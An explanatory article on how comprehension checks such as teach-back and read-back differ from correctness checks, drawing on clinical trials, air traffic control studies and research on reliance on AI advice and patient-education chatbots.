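# Comprehension checks and correctness checks when people rely on AI advice

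## Two ways advice can fail, and the check for each

A comprehension check tests whether a person understood the advice they received, and a correctness check tests whether that advice was right. Medicine and aviation have long relied on comprehension checks. The best studied is teach-back, in which a patient restates a clinician's instructions in their own words and the clinician corrects and repeats them until the restatement matches. Doctors, programmers and members of the public now also take advice from AI systems, and there are many proposals for keeping that advice from doing harm, such as having a person approve the output before anyone uses it, having the AI explain its answer, or having a second AI argue against the first. Some of these are correctness checks, but others show only that the person understood the advice, and the two kinds can look much alike.

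Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 10 mg of a drug twice a day. That dose is right for most people, but if this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, the right dose is 5 mg twice a day and the doctor's advice is wrong. Whether the advice is right or wrong, the patient may understand it correctly or misunderstand it, for example as 10 mg once a day, so there are four possible cases.

| The advice | What the patient understands | What the patient does | Comprehension check | Correctness check |
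|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: the patient needs 10 mg twice a day | 10 mg twice a day | Takes 20 mg a day, the dose they need | Pass | Pass |
| Right: the patient needs 10 mg twice a day | 10 mg once a day | Takes 10 mg a day, half of what they need | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong: the patient needs 5 mg twice a day | 10 mg twice a day | Takes 20 mg a day, double what they need | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong: the patient needs 5 mg twice a day | 10 mg once a day | Takes 10 mg a day, the right total by luck, but in one dose instead of two | Fail | Fail |

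The comprehension check compares the patient's understanding with the message. The doctor and patient can do this in about a minute, without a laboratory or reference book. The correctness check compares the message with the facts, in this case what the drug will do in this patient's body. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the check relies on a stand-in, such as a dosing table, a blood test of kidney function, or a pharmacist's calculation of the dose from the chart. The stand-in has to come from a source other than the message.

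In the third case the patient says, "I take 10 mg in the morning and 10 mg in the evening." The doctor is satisfied because the patient has repeated the instruction perfectly, but the exchange didn't cover the patient's kidneys. The patient goes home and takes a double dose, probably more reliably than a confused patient would have.

In the fourth case, the patient misunderstands the doctor and plans to take 10 mg a day, which happens to be the right total. The comprehension check exposes the misunderstanding and the doctor corrects it. The check has worked as designed, but the patient now takes 20 mg a day, twice the right dose. The example is contrived, and it doesn't justify leaving patients confused. If the patient had instead come away with 10 mg four times a day, the correction would have helped. A comprehension check brings what people do closer to what the adviser said, so how much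 it helps depends on how good the advice was.

Hospital guidance already separates the two checks. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, publishes instructions for teach-back. AHRQ's *Tool* describes the method as a way for clinicians to confirm that they have explained something clearly and that the patient has understood it. In one example, similar to the case above, a pharmacist describes the dose and timing of a new medicine, then asks the patient to explain them back. Teach-back is useful because patients who are asked "Do you understand?" often say yes when they don't, either because they think they do or because they are embarrassed.

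A second AHRQ guide is for staff who telephone patients two or three days after they leave hospital. It tells the caller to repeat the teach-back "until the patient can correctly describe your directions", and adds that this tests how well the caller explained things, not the patient's knowledge. The teach-back compares the patient's answer with the caller's directions, so the directions themselves need a separate check before the call. The caller compares the medicine list in the hospital's discharge summary with the list in the patient's care plan, looks for harmful drug interactions, and takes any problem to the hospital team or the patient's own doctor.

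Even that preparation is only partly a correctness check. Comparing two lists will reveal a dose that someone copied wrongly from one to the other, but not a wrong dose that appears in both. Searching for interactions goes further because it checks the list against what is known about the drugs.

### Slips and mistakes

Advice can be wrong because the adviser misspoke or because the adviser was wrong to begin with. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by whether the action went as the person intended. If it did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If it did but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a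 patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they do not know that kidney disease requires one.

Medicine adopted the distinction under other names. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* called the failure to carry out a plan as intended an error of execution, and the use of a wrong plan an error of planning.

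An adviser makes a slip when they say something other than what they meant, and a mistake when what they meant was wrong. Suppose a doctor is telling a patient what dose to take. The doctor makes a mistake if the dose they have in mind is not the one the patient needs, and a slip if they say a different dose from the one they have in mind. The patient misunderstands if they come away with a dose other than the one the doctor said.

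A doctor who listens to a patient's restatement compares it with what they have in mind, not with a recording of what they said. Say the doctor worked out 5 mg correctly but said "10 mg". When the patient repeats "10 mg twice a day", the doctor may notice the error and correct it. Even if the doctor concludes that the patient misheard, the dose still comes out right. Now say the doctor never thought about the patient's kidneys and meant 10 mg all along. The restatement matches what the doctor meant, so nothing sounds wrong unless hearing the dose aloud makes somebody think again. A comprehension check can therefore catch some slips, as a by-product, but it is much less likely to catch mistakes.

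For an AI adviser, the nearest thing to what it "meant" is often the record it is working from. If the patient's chart lists 5 mg and the system outputs 10 mg, the error resembles a slip, and anyone can find it by comparing the two. If the chart itself lists the wrong dose, a system that relays it accurately passes on the prescriber's mistake. If the system works out the dose itself, there may be no record to check the answer against.

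### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

So far the patient has done whatever they understood, but people also decline to follow advice that they understand well enough. AHRQ's guide for callers describes a woman who had not filled her prescription for a high blood pressure drug because she believed that the proper treatment was to reduce stress and emotional excitement. The caller had to persuade her that the drug worked before it made sense to check that she knew how to take it.

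Research on AI advice has a pair of terms for the two ways of responding badly. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The idea is older than language models: *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. (Some writers also count it as overreliance when a person hands a decision to a machine that should not have it, whether or not the answer turns out wrong.)

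Both terms describe what people do, not how much they trust the adviser. Results alone aren't enough to judge either one, because someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will do well on average. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that such a person is merely complying, and reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A patient who takes any dose that a reliable doctor names will take the wrong one as readily as the right one. That patient belongs in the third row of the table, and restating the dose won't change that.

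*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a paper on chatbots for India's community health workers, argues that overreliance, or acting on incorrect advice, is worse than rejecting correct advice. A worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose, while one who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. The argument is good when the fallback is decent, but weaker for a patient who rejects the right dose and takes nothing. It also weakens as AI advice improves on what people would have done without it.

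Automation bias, a habit of mind that contributes to overreliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use a standard definition in which the machine's cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, prescribing software doesn't flag a patient's kidney problem, and the doctor doesn't look at the blood results. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the doctor prescribes the 10 mg dose the software recommends, although the blood results on the same screen point to 5 mg.

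The omission error is easy to overlook because there was no advice to check, but a doctor who takes the lack of advice as approval has still relied on the machine.

### Why AI advice sharpens the question

Human advice can fail in these ways too, as when a patient follows a doctor's mistaken advice. But four features of AI advice make it harder for someone who understands the advice to know whether it is right.

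Fluency is one cause of overreliance on AI advice. A junior doctor who is unsure of a dose may visibly hesitate or look it up, but a language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), models' ability to produce plausible but false content raises the risk of overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* adds other causes, including systems that give no dependable estimate of their own uncertainty, interfaces that do nothing to slow users down, and organisations that treat the AI as an authority. All of these make checking seem unnecessary. Clear prose also makes advice easier to restate, so users should tend to pass comprehension checks on fluent advice whether or not the advice is good.

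Another reason people accept wrong advice is that AI advice is so often right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that AI systems now match or outperform people in parts of medical diagnosis, in geopolitical forecasting and in spotting misinformation. Habitually accepting all the advice from such a system looks reasonable. Because wrong advice is rare, people get little practice in recognising it and few reminders that it exists.

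Advice can also fail when the adviser knows more than the person receiving it. Patients have always been in this position, and they rely on doctors and pharmacists to check their prescriptions. When an AI advises the doctor, the doctor is still expected to check the advice; Berger and colleagues cite the European AI Act, which requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. But if the AI knows more than the doctor, the doctor is in roughly the patient's position, able to follow the recommendation and explain it to a colleague but not to judge whether it is correct. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do.

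Finally, the AI may run the comprehension check itself. In *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026) propose software that listens to a patient restate the advice and scores how well they understood it, because teach-back takes up staff time and dentists do it inconsistently. But the score only measures whether the restatement matches the advice. If the same system wrote the advice and scores the restatement, a perfect score shows that the patient agrees with the system, but the clinic's record looks as if the advice itself had been verified.

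Systems that talk to patients already contain both kinds of check. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Hippocratic AI's voice agents, which telephone patients. One component checks whether the amount of medicine a patient reports taking matches the prescribed dose. A patient who reports taking 10 mg twice a day, as prescribed, passes this check even if the prescriber chose the wrong dose. For over-the-counter medicines, another component compares the reported amount with the manufacturer's recommended range. Because that range doesn't depend on the conversation or on anyone's instructions to the patient, this check can catch a wrong dose even when everybody agrees on it.

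The company's later system has handled more than 10 million patient calls. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the system's goal from a "correct answer" to "safe completion", which includes the patient having understood. The system repeats details such as the name of a medicine to the patient and stores them only once the patient confirms them. Here the AI is the recipient, and the confirmation protects against mishearing. Separate supervisor models look for dangers such as an overdose, which is a different task from making sure both parties have the same number.

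*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two measurements most clearly. It tests AI systems that would teach patients about their care on leaving hospital. Each system talks to a simulated patient, another language model playing a person with a given personality, education and memory. The designers first remove the clinical facts from the simulated patient's instructions, so that its later answers reflect what it learned in the conversation. After the conversation, the simulated patient answers six questions about its care, and a third model, acting as judge, scores the answers against the hospital's discharge note. In a separate audit, the judge splits the teaching into single claims and gives each one two labels. The first label records whether the note supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The second records whether the claim is appropriate, questionable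 or harmful on clinical merit alone.

If a discharge note wrongly gives 10 mg twice a day for a patient who needs 5, the AI can explain that dose clearly and the simulated patient can repeat it. The comprehension score is then perfect, and the note supports the claim. Only the label for clinical merit can expose the error, and only if the judging model identifies 10 mg as too much for this patient's kidneys.

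## How teach-back works and what the clinical trials found

In teach-back, a doctor explains something, asks the patient to describe it, checks the answer against the explanation, and explains again if they don't match. For example, a doctor who has told a patient to take one 10 mg pill twice a day might say, "I'd like to know whether I was clear. How will you take these at home?" The patient answers, "One pill in the morning." The patient has left out the evening dose, so the doctor explains it differently, perhaps by tying each pill to a meal, and asks again. This time the patient says, "One with breakfast and one with dinner," which is correct, so the doctor moves on.

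In AHRQ's instructions for clinics, the clinician asks the patient an open question. Patients may look at a handout while they answer but shouldn't read it aloud, and a patient who repeats the clinician's phrases may not have understood them. If the answer is wrong, the clinician explains the point in a different way. The clinician also breaks the information into small pieces and has the patient teach back each one before starting the next.

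When patients have to do something with their hands, the clinician can ask for a demonstration, which AHRQ calls the show-me method. The patient counts out a day's pills or uses an inhaler while the clinician watches. This can reveal errors that don't come up in conversation, since many patients who can state their dose correctly measure it incorrectly. The loop needs its repeat step because some patients still make mistakes in the demonstration after the first round. *Teach-back* (2020), by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, summarises a study of 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease, in which 86% used their inhalers correctly after one round of teach-back and all did after a second.

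Talevski and colleagues describe the teach-back loop as continuing "until the patient can correctly recall the information that was given". *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) treats it as complete once the patient has put an adequate understanding into words. Both compare the patient's answer with the clinician's message. If a pharmacist has already told the patient the right dose and the doctor then gives a wrong one, the loop can lead the patient to replace the right dose with the wrong one, unless the doctor stops to reconsider.

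A method built this way should most improve outcomes that depend directly on the message, such as what patients remember, and have less effect on outcomes that also depend on many other things, such as whether patients are readmitted to hospital. The evidence mostly fits this, though it is weaker than one would expect from the number of favourable studies.

### What patients know and remember

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies published up to July 2019 and judged teach-back effective in 19 of them. Only nine of the 20 were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated four studies high in quality and seven weak. The studies measured outcomes as different as inhaler technique and happiness, at times ranging from the end of the lesson to three months later. The count of 19 out of 20 doesn't measure how large the effects were or how long they lasted.

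Some of the clearest results come from emergency departments, where patients hear a lot of new information in a few minutes and then go home. In a randomised trial by Griffey and colleagues, one of those 20 studies, 408 patients with limited health literacy received either standard discharge instructions or standard instructions plus teach-back. The teach-back patients better understood their medicines, their care at home and their follow-up appointments, but were no more satisfied. In a non-randomised comparison by Slater and colleagues, patients recalled 82% of their discharge instructions with teach-back and 70% without.

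In a Dutch study, teach-back improved patients' understanding, but the benefit faded quickly. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (2020), by Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, followed 483 patients who left an emergency department with a new medical problem. The first 239 had the usual talk with a doctor. For the next 244, a nurse stayed after the doctor left and ran teach-back. A researcher who had listened to the talk then asked each patient about the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up and the symptoms that should bring them back. Among patients who had only the usual talk, 49% did not fully understand at least one of these, compared with 12% after teach-back. Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of a talk of just over three minutes. Many corrections were small, such as whether to take a medicine two or three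 times a day.

Two to four days later the researchers telephoned and asked the same questions. By then 53% of the usual-care group and 34% of the teach-back group had a gap, so about half of the advantage had gone. The researchers did not randomise patients, and the groups came from different months, though they were similar in age and in the complexity of their problems. In an older study of 171 people with type 2 diabetes, which Talevski and colleagues rated weak, teach-back similarly improved what patients recalled straight after a lesson but made no difference two weeks later.

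*The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (Zeng, Li and Liu, 2026) found longer-lasting gains in the records of 210 patients who had surgery for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Eight weeks after surgery, 96% of those taught with teach-back had "mastered" their health education, compared with 89% of those given routine nursing. Mastery required only 20 of 42 points. With a stricter bar of 38 points, the gap was larger, at 55% against 40%. But the routine patients had their operations in the year before the hospital introduced teach-back, and the later patients also had a specially trained team of six nurses. The study therefore can't separate the effect of teach-back from that of the team or anything else that changed in the meantime.

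Without a control group, it is even harder to know what produced an improvement. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, Parikh, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2025) tested 120 hospital patients before and after a doctor gave them a one-page summary, talked them through it and used teach-back. Average understanding of medication changes rose from 1.18 to 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 2. The second test came about 10 to 15 minutes after the first. Patients who had just read a clear summary would presumably have improved even without restating it.

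*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues of randomised teach-back trials with adult patients and their carers. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect on knowledge, but did find improvements in people's confidence and in some health behaviours. The certainty of that evidence was low to very low. If teach-back worked by improving understanding, one would expect the reverse, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from something else, such as the extra attention.

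### Whether people act on the advice

The best evidence that teach-back changes what people do comes from studies of parents giving medicine to children. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. In one, by Yin and colleagues, parents received plain-language instructions with pictures, a demonstration of the dose, a standard measuring tool and teach-back. Of these parents, 5% gave a daily medicine at a dose more than 20% off the recommended one, compared with 48% of parents who had standard counselling. In another, Carroll and colleagues checked doses at home about two days after the child left hospital and found errors among 30% of parents who had received a similar package and 54% of those who had not. The reviewers rated the certainty of the dosing evidence as moderate, their highest rating for any outcome.

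Those trials tested teach-back as part of a package. A picture showing how far to fill a syringe could prevent many wrong doses without any conversation, and none of these results shows how much restating the instructions added.

Two smaller trials in the same review come closer to isolating the effect of teach-back, because their comparison groups also had good teaching. Chen and colleagues used visual aids to show 85 parents and carers how much fluoride toothpaste to put on a young child's brush, and asked about half of them to teach it back as well. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Zelhagh and colleagues compared teach-back with multimedia lessons and with routine education for children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers. Teach-back clearly beat routine education but did no better than multimedia.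 Long-term blood sugar fell so much in both the teach-back and multimedia groups that Şenol and colleagues doubt the results. With 20 families in each group, the trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit of teach-back over multimedia.

A larger trial in China gave both groups the same lessons. In *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a coin toss to assign 258 women with limited health literacy to three education sessions around the birth of a child, with or without teach-back at the end. The teach-back group were more likely to breastfeed exclusively, attend the 42-day check-up and have their babies vaccinated. They also had fewer cases of breast inflammation, and their babies had less nappy rash. But they spent 40 more minutes with a nurse, 165 in total compared with 125 for the control group. A fair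 test of teach-back would give both groups the same amount of time, perhaps by letting the control group ask questions.

Evidence on whether teach-back helps adults take their medicines as prescribed is mixed. In a randomised trial of 83 people with diabetes in Iran, listed by Talevski and colleagues, the teach-back group followed their medication and diet plans more closely at six weeks. In an Indian study of 98 people with diabetes, those who had been missing doses improved over two months, but the study had no comparison group.

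The result for stroke patients is less encouraging. *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* (Lindblom, Ytterberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 patients who had teach-back and a structured discharge letter with 21 who had neither. A week after leaving hospital, the teach-back group agreed more strongly that they understood what their medicines were for and how to take them. But the groups did equally well when asked which medicines were new or changed, and why, with their answers checked against medical records. The groups also didn't differ in how faithfully they said they took their medicines, though most patients gave themselves a perfect score, which left little room for improvement.

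The study is too small to show that teach-back failed. But its one positive finding came from asking patients whether they understood, and clinicians use teach-back because people's answers to that question are unreliable.

### Why readmissions fell in some programmes

Some programmes that include teach-back report large falls in hospital readmissions within 30 days. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, described a pilot unit where readmissions for heart failure dropped from 28% to 14%. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026), by Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, cites a rural programme that cut 30-day readmissions by 37% with an integrated care plan that included teach-back. Seely and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Oh and colleagues that found a 45% reduction in the odds of readmission (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.91),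 based on three studies with a high risk that the groups differed from the start.

The study that most directly tested whether better answers go with better outcomes found no link. Seely and colleagues report that White and colleagues taught 276 heart-failure patients with teach-back over 13 months, tested their recall in hospital and again about a week after discharge, and compared the results with readmission records. Patients who were taught for longer remembered more, but those who knew more were no less likely to return to hospital. Seely and colleagues also describe a second heart-failure study, which found that knowledge improved but faded with time, and that teach-back was not linked to readmission.

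These findings can all be true. An integrated care plan changes many things at once, and a hospital that launches one may make other improvements in the same year. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Everyone in White and colleagues' study had teach-back, so the result can't show what would have happened without it. The result does count against the simple assumption that patients who answer correctly will follow the plan and therefore stay well. Reciting an instruction to weigh oneself daily is easier than following it, and heart failure can get worse even in someone who can recite every instruction.

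Rosa and colleagues reviewed 18 cardiovascular studies, five of them randomised, and found that knowledge and self-care improved more consistently than readmission did. *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence*, an earlier review of studies in chronic disease, also found that readmission tended to improve, but inconsistently.

### How often clinicians do it, and how patients take it

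Outside trials, a programme may fail because clinicians don't do teach-back, and they overestimate how often they do it. Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019), in *Perception Versus Reality*, asked 16 junior doctors at two clinics near Atlanta how often they used teach-back, then audiotaped 80 of their appointments. The doctors believed they used it 60% of the time. On the tapes, they used it in two appointments, or 2.5%.

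After one hour of training, teach-back use rose to 41 of 78 appointments, or 53%. Six of the 16 doctors still never used it, and the recordings covered only the three months after the training. Training is sometimes less effective than that. In *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training*, none of the eight junior doctors who answered a survey after the course said that, in most of their remote visits, they asked patients to explain things in their own words.

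Some of the reluctance comes from how the question feels. Some health workers interviewed for *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* found it unnatural, and some lost confidence. In *Enhancing communication skills for telehealth*, a nurse on an Australian helpline for parents thought a caller had felt embarrassed and "put on the spot". In *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) found seven studies of teach-back in emergency departments. Together, the studies showed better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction, and patients in one of them called teach-back "condescending".

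Tone probably explains part of this. In the two appointments where Feinberg and colleagues observed teach-back before the training, the doctor quizzed the patient. One asked about a migraine drug, "How did I say take it?" After the training, doctors were more likely to begin by admitting that they had covered a lot. The complaint also isn't universal. In one hospital study in Talevski and colleagues' review, patient satisfaction rose from 30% to 77% after nurses adopted the method.

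### What counts as a right answer

The doctor who asked "How did I say take it?" was explicitly asking the patient to reproduce the doctor's instructions. Researchers who study patients' understanding usually set the same task, so their scores show how well patients can reproduce what they were told.

The clearest case is *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2024), a study of written instructions that did not use teach-back. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic interviewed patients leaving the emergency department of a US veterans' hospital. They asked each patient six questions, about the diagnosis, new medicines, care at home, how long the illness would last, reasons to return and whom to see next, then asked the patient's own clinician the same questions. A patient's answer earned one point if it agreed with the clinician's, half a point if it partly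 agreed and nothing if it didn't. The 20 patients who had new standardised instructions scored higher than the 25 who had the old ones.

Suppose the clinician in such a study diagnoses a strained muscle when the patient really has a broken rib. The patient gets the point for answering "a strained muscle" and loses it for saying they suspect a fracture. Russell and colleagues did include a correctness check, in which three emergency physicians reviewed the standard instructions for accuracy before anyone used them. But that review covered the general text for each diagnosis, so it couldn't establish that a given patient had the diagnosis on the sheet.

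The teach-back studies differ in their standards, but none of those below would reliably expose a clinician's mistake.

| Study | What the patient's answer had to match | What happens if the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | What the doctor said at discharge, on the topics the doctor raised | A patient who repeats the error gets full marks |
| Parikh and colleagues | The treating doctor's own view of a full answer | The error counts as full understanding, unless the doctor has second thoughts |
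| Lindblom and colleagues | The medical record | The error counts as knowledge if the record contains it too |
| Zeng and colleagues | A questionnaire of 21 items on the disease and its care | General questions are unlikely to touch on an error in one patient's treatment |

Parikh and colleagues gave their doctors an example of how to mark patients' answers. For a patient admitted with heart failure, "heart failure" was a full answer and "shortness of breath" a partial one. If the diagnosis was wrong, a patient who said only "shortness of breath" would be more accurate than one who said "heart failure", but would get half the score.

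The Dutch emergency study shows a similar problem with information that doctors left out. Doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms should bring them back. The researchers didn't ask the other patients about these symptoms, because they wanted to measure how well patients understood what they had been told. That was reasonable, but it meant a patient could leave without knowing when to return and still count as having understood everything. Some patients with fractures did learn the warning signs from the nurse who put on the cast.

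Even the dosing trials, where researchers watched parents measure the medicine, have the same limit. Yin and colleagues counted an error when the amount differed too much from the recommended dose. That seems to mean the prescribed dose, so a parent who accurately measured out a wrong prescription would not be counted as making an error.

It also matters who runs teach-back, because only the doctor knows what they meant to say. In Talevski and colleagues' review, nurses ran it in nine of the 20 studies and research staff in eight. In the Dutch study, the doctor had left the room. A nurse working without the doctor can compare the patient's answer only with what the doctor said aloud, which makes the doctor's slips harder to catch. But an experienced nurse might know that 10 mg is too much for this patient and speak up. The studies did not measure how often nurses missed or caught such slips.

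Outcomes such as readmission and breast inflammation don't depend on anybody's marking, so they test the advice itself, but only on average. Both groups in a trial receive advice of the same quality, and the teach-back group understands it better. If that group fares better, the advice was mostly worth following. A few patients who received bad advice, and followed it more faithfully because of teach-back, would not show up in the average.

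To find out whether teach-back catches mistakes, researchers would need to plant known errors in the advice and measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong advice that recipients reject or correct. They would ask only half of the participants to restate the advice, then compare the two groups' catch rates. None of the 20 studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed or the nine trials that Şenol and colleagues reviewed is described as having done this. One obvious reason is that it would be unethical to send a sick person home with a wrong dose. Volunteers acting as patients could take part safely, provided that the researchers told them about the errors before they left.

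### Chatbots that run the loop

Clinicians rarely do teach-back, so a machine that does it every time is appealing. Several research groups have built chatbots that question patients about their care. Most of these chatbots quiz patients on particular points instead of asking them to explain the information in their own words, so their method is similar to teach-back but not the same.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *EHRTutor*, describe a system that reads a patient's discharge instructions, writes questions about them, teaches the patient by discussing those questions, and ends with a summary. *PaniniQA* (2023) follows a similar plan, using a language model to write questions meant to help the patient understand the important medical events in the discharge instructions. ChatGPT then grades each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect and writes a reply meant to improve the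 patient's understanding. The software thus performs the step of teach-back in which a clinician checks the patient's answer and explains again.

Both systems draw their questions from the discharge instruction, so the instruction serves as the answer key, including any errors in it. A current language model may well be able to flag a wrong dose as suspicious, particularly if it has the patient's kidney results, but somebody has to provide those results and ask it to check the dose. A model asked only to mark the patient's answers can do so perfectly without catching the error.

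The marking also depends on transcribing the patient's words correctly. Thakkar and colleagues, who propose scoring spoken restatements in dentistry, cite research in which good speech-recognition systems got 10% to 15% of words wrong in structured clinical conversations. They argue that this is accurate enough to judge understanding, because small errors seldom change the meaning. That is true of most sentences, but a single wrong number can change a dose. If the system transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it will either correct a patient who was right or pass one who was wrong.

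No trial of these systems appears to have measured whether real patients understood more or did better after going home. Zhang and colleagues had language models and medical experts judge their chatbot's conversations, and both preferred the chatbot to a simpler version.

A later paper, *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), built the comprehension test into the chatbot's training. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The rewards came from simulated comprehension tests, so the chatbot learned to talk in ways that raised the score. This is a sensible way to train a chatbot to explain clearly, but if the test answers come from the patient's record, it also rewards the chatbot for teaching any errors in the record, such as a wrong dose. A chatbot that said, "Please check this with your doctor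 before you take it," might leave the patient less sure of the dose and so earn a lower reward.

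## Read-back in laboratories and air traffic control

Read-back is a narrower check than teach-back. The recipient repeats the message word for word or item by item, without having to explain it, and the sender confirms that they repeated it correctly. Read-back suits doses, test results and altitudes, where a single wrong digit matters and the recipient usually knows what to do with the number.

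In a read-back, the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repeat is correct. AHRQ calls this a check-back. In its example, a doctor telephones an order for amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse writes the order in the chart and reads it back, and the doctor says, "Correct." If the nurse had written 10 days, the doctor could have corrected it before anyone gave the drug.

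Repeating a message back is good evidence that it was received, but not that it was understood. A nurse who had never heard of amoxicillin could read back an order for it perfectly. AHRQ, however, describes the repeat as acknowledging that the message was "received and correctly understood".

The last step fails if the sender doesn't notice that the repeat is wrong. Suppose the nurse reads back "10 days" and the doctor, already thinking about the next patient, says "Correct." The nurse now has a wrong order that the doctor has confirmed. Aviation researchers call the sender's failure a hearback error.

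As with teach-back, a perfect exchange doesn't check whether the order itself is right. An order for amoxicillin for a patient allergic to penicillin will pass all three steps unless the nurse knows about the allergy and speaks up.

### Telephoned laboratory results

Hospital laboratories telephone results that need urgent action. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested asking recipients to repeat these results at three health care organisations. In 822 calls, the repeats exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers corrected. Calls to doctors had the highest error rate (6 of 95). Asking for the repeat and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error corrected, which is a short time to spend preventing treatment based on a wrong number.

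The 29 errors were only the ones somebody noticed. If a doctor repeated a result wrongly and the caller missed it, the call would presumably have counted as correct.

The study also couldn't detect a wrong result that the caller read out and the recipient repeated correctly. Suppose a technician reports a potassium level of 6.8, which is dangerously high. If the screen shows 5.8, the technician has made a slip and may notice it when the doctor repeats "6.8". But if somebody put this patient's name on another patient's blood sample, the screen also shows 6.8, so reading the result again would not reveal the error. The doctor then treats a patient whose potassium may be normal. Testing a fresh sample could reveal the error.

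Read-back may also help people take in information. In *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (2014), anaesthetists who read an item back were 8.27 times more likely to know it than those who said nothing, and those who gave some other spoken reply were 3.16 times more likely. Some of this difference probably arises because people can only read back what they have heard.

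### How often controllers miss a wrong read-back

Air traffic controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them. US controllers must make sure that each readback is correct. Researchers have measured how well this works by listening to recordings and counting the pilots' readback errors and how many of them controllers did not correct.

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of recordings from June 2016. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions to aircraft en route between airports. Pilots read back nine of them wrongly, and controllers failed to correct two of the nine. Eight errors involved radio frequencies and one an altitude.

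Controllers missed a larger share of errors in approach control, which handles aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight US facilities. About 1% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers missed or failed to correct 40% of those, or about four in every thousand read-backs. Errors were more common when the controller put more information into one message.

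*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reviews measurements that include a later approach-control study with much worse figures.

| Setting | Pilots' error rate | Share of errors left uncorrected | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 study | 0.76% | 11% | Lennertz and colleagues |
| Approach control, 1996 study | About 1% | 40% | Cardosi and colleagues |
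| Approach control, later study | 6% | 92% | Chen and colleagues |
| En route, 2016 recordings | 0.77% | 22% | Lennertz and colleagues |

The en route percentages for uncorrected errors rest on very few cases, so the difference between 11% and 22% means little. The 6% and 92% may reflect a different way of counting, since a strict definition of an error can easily produce such numbers. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, counted a changed word as an error even if the number was right. Under their rules, a pilot who answered "climb and maintain one two thousand" with "up to twelve thousand" made an error, although a controller who let it pass would have missed nothing important.

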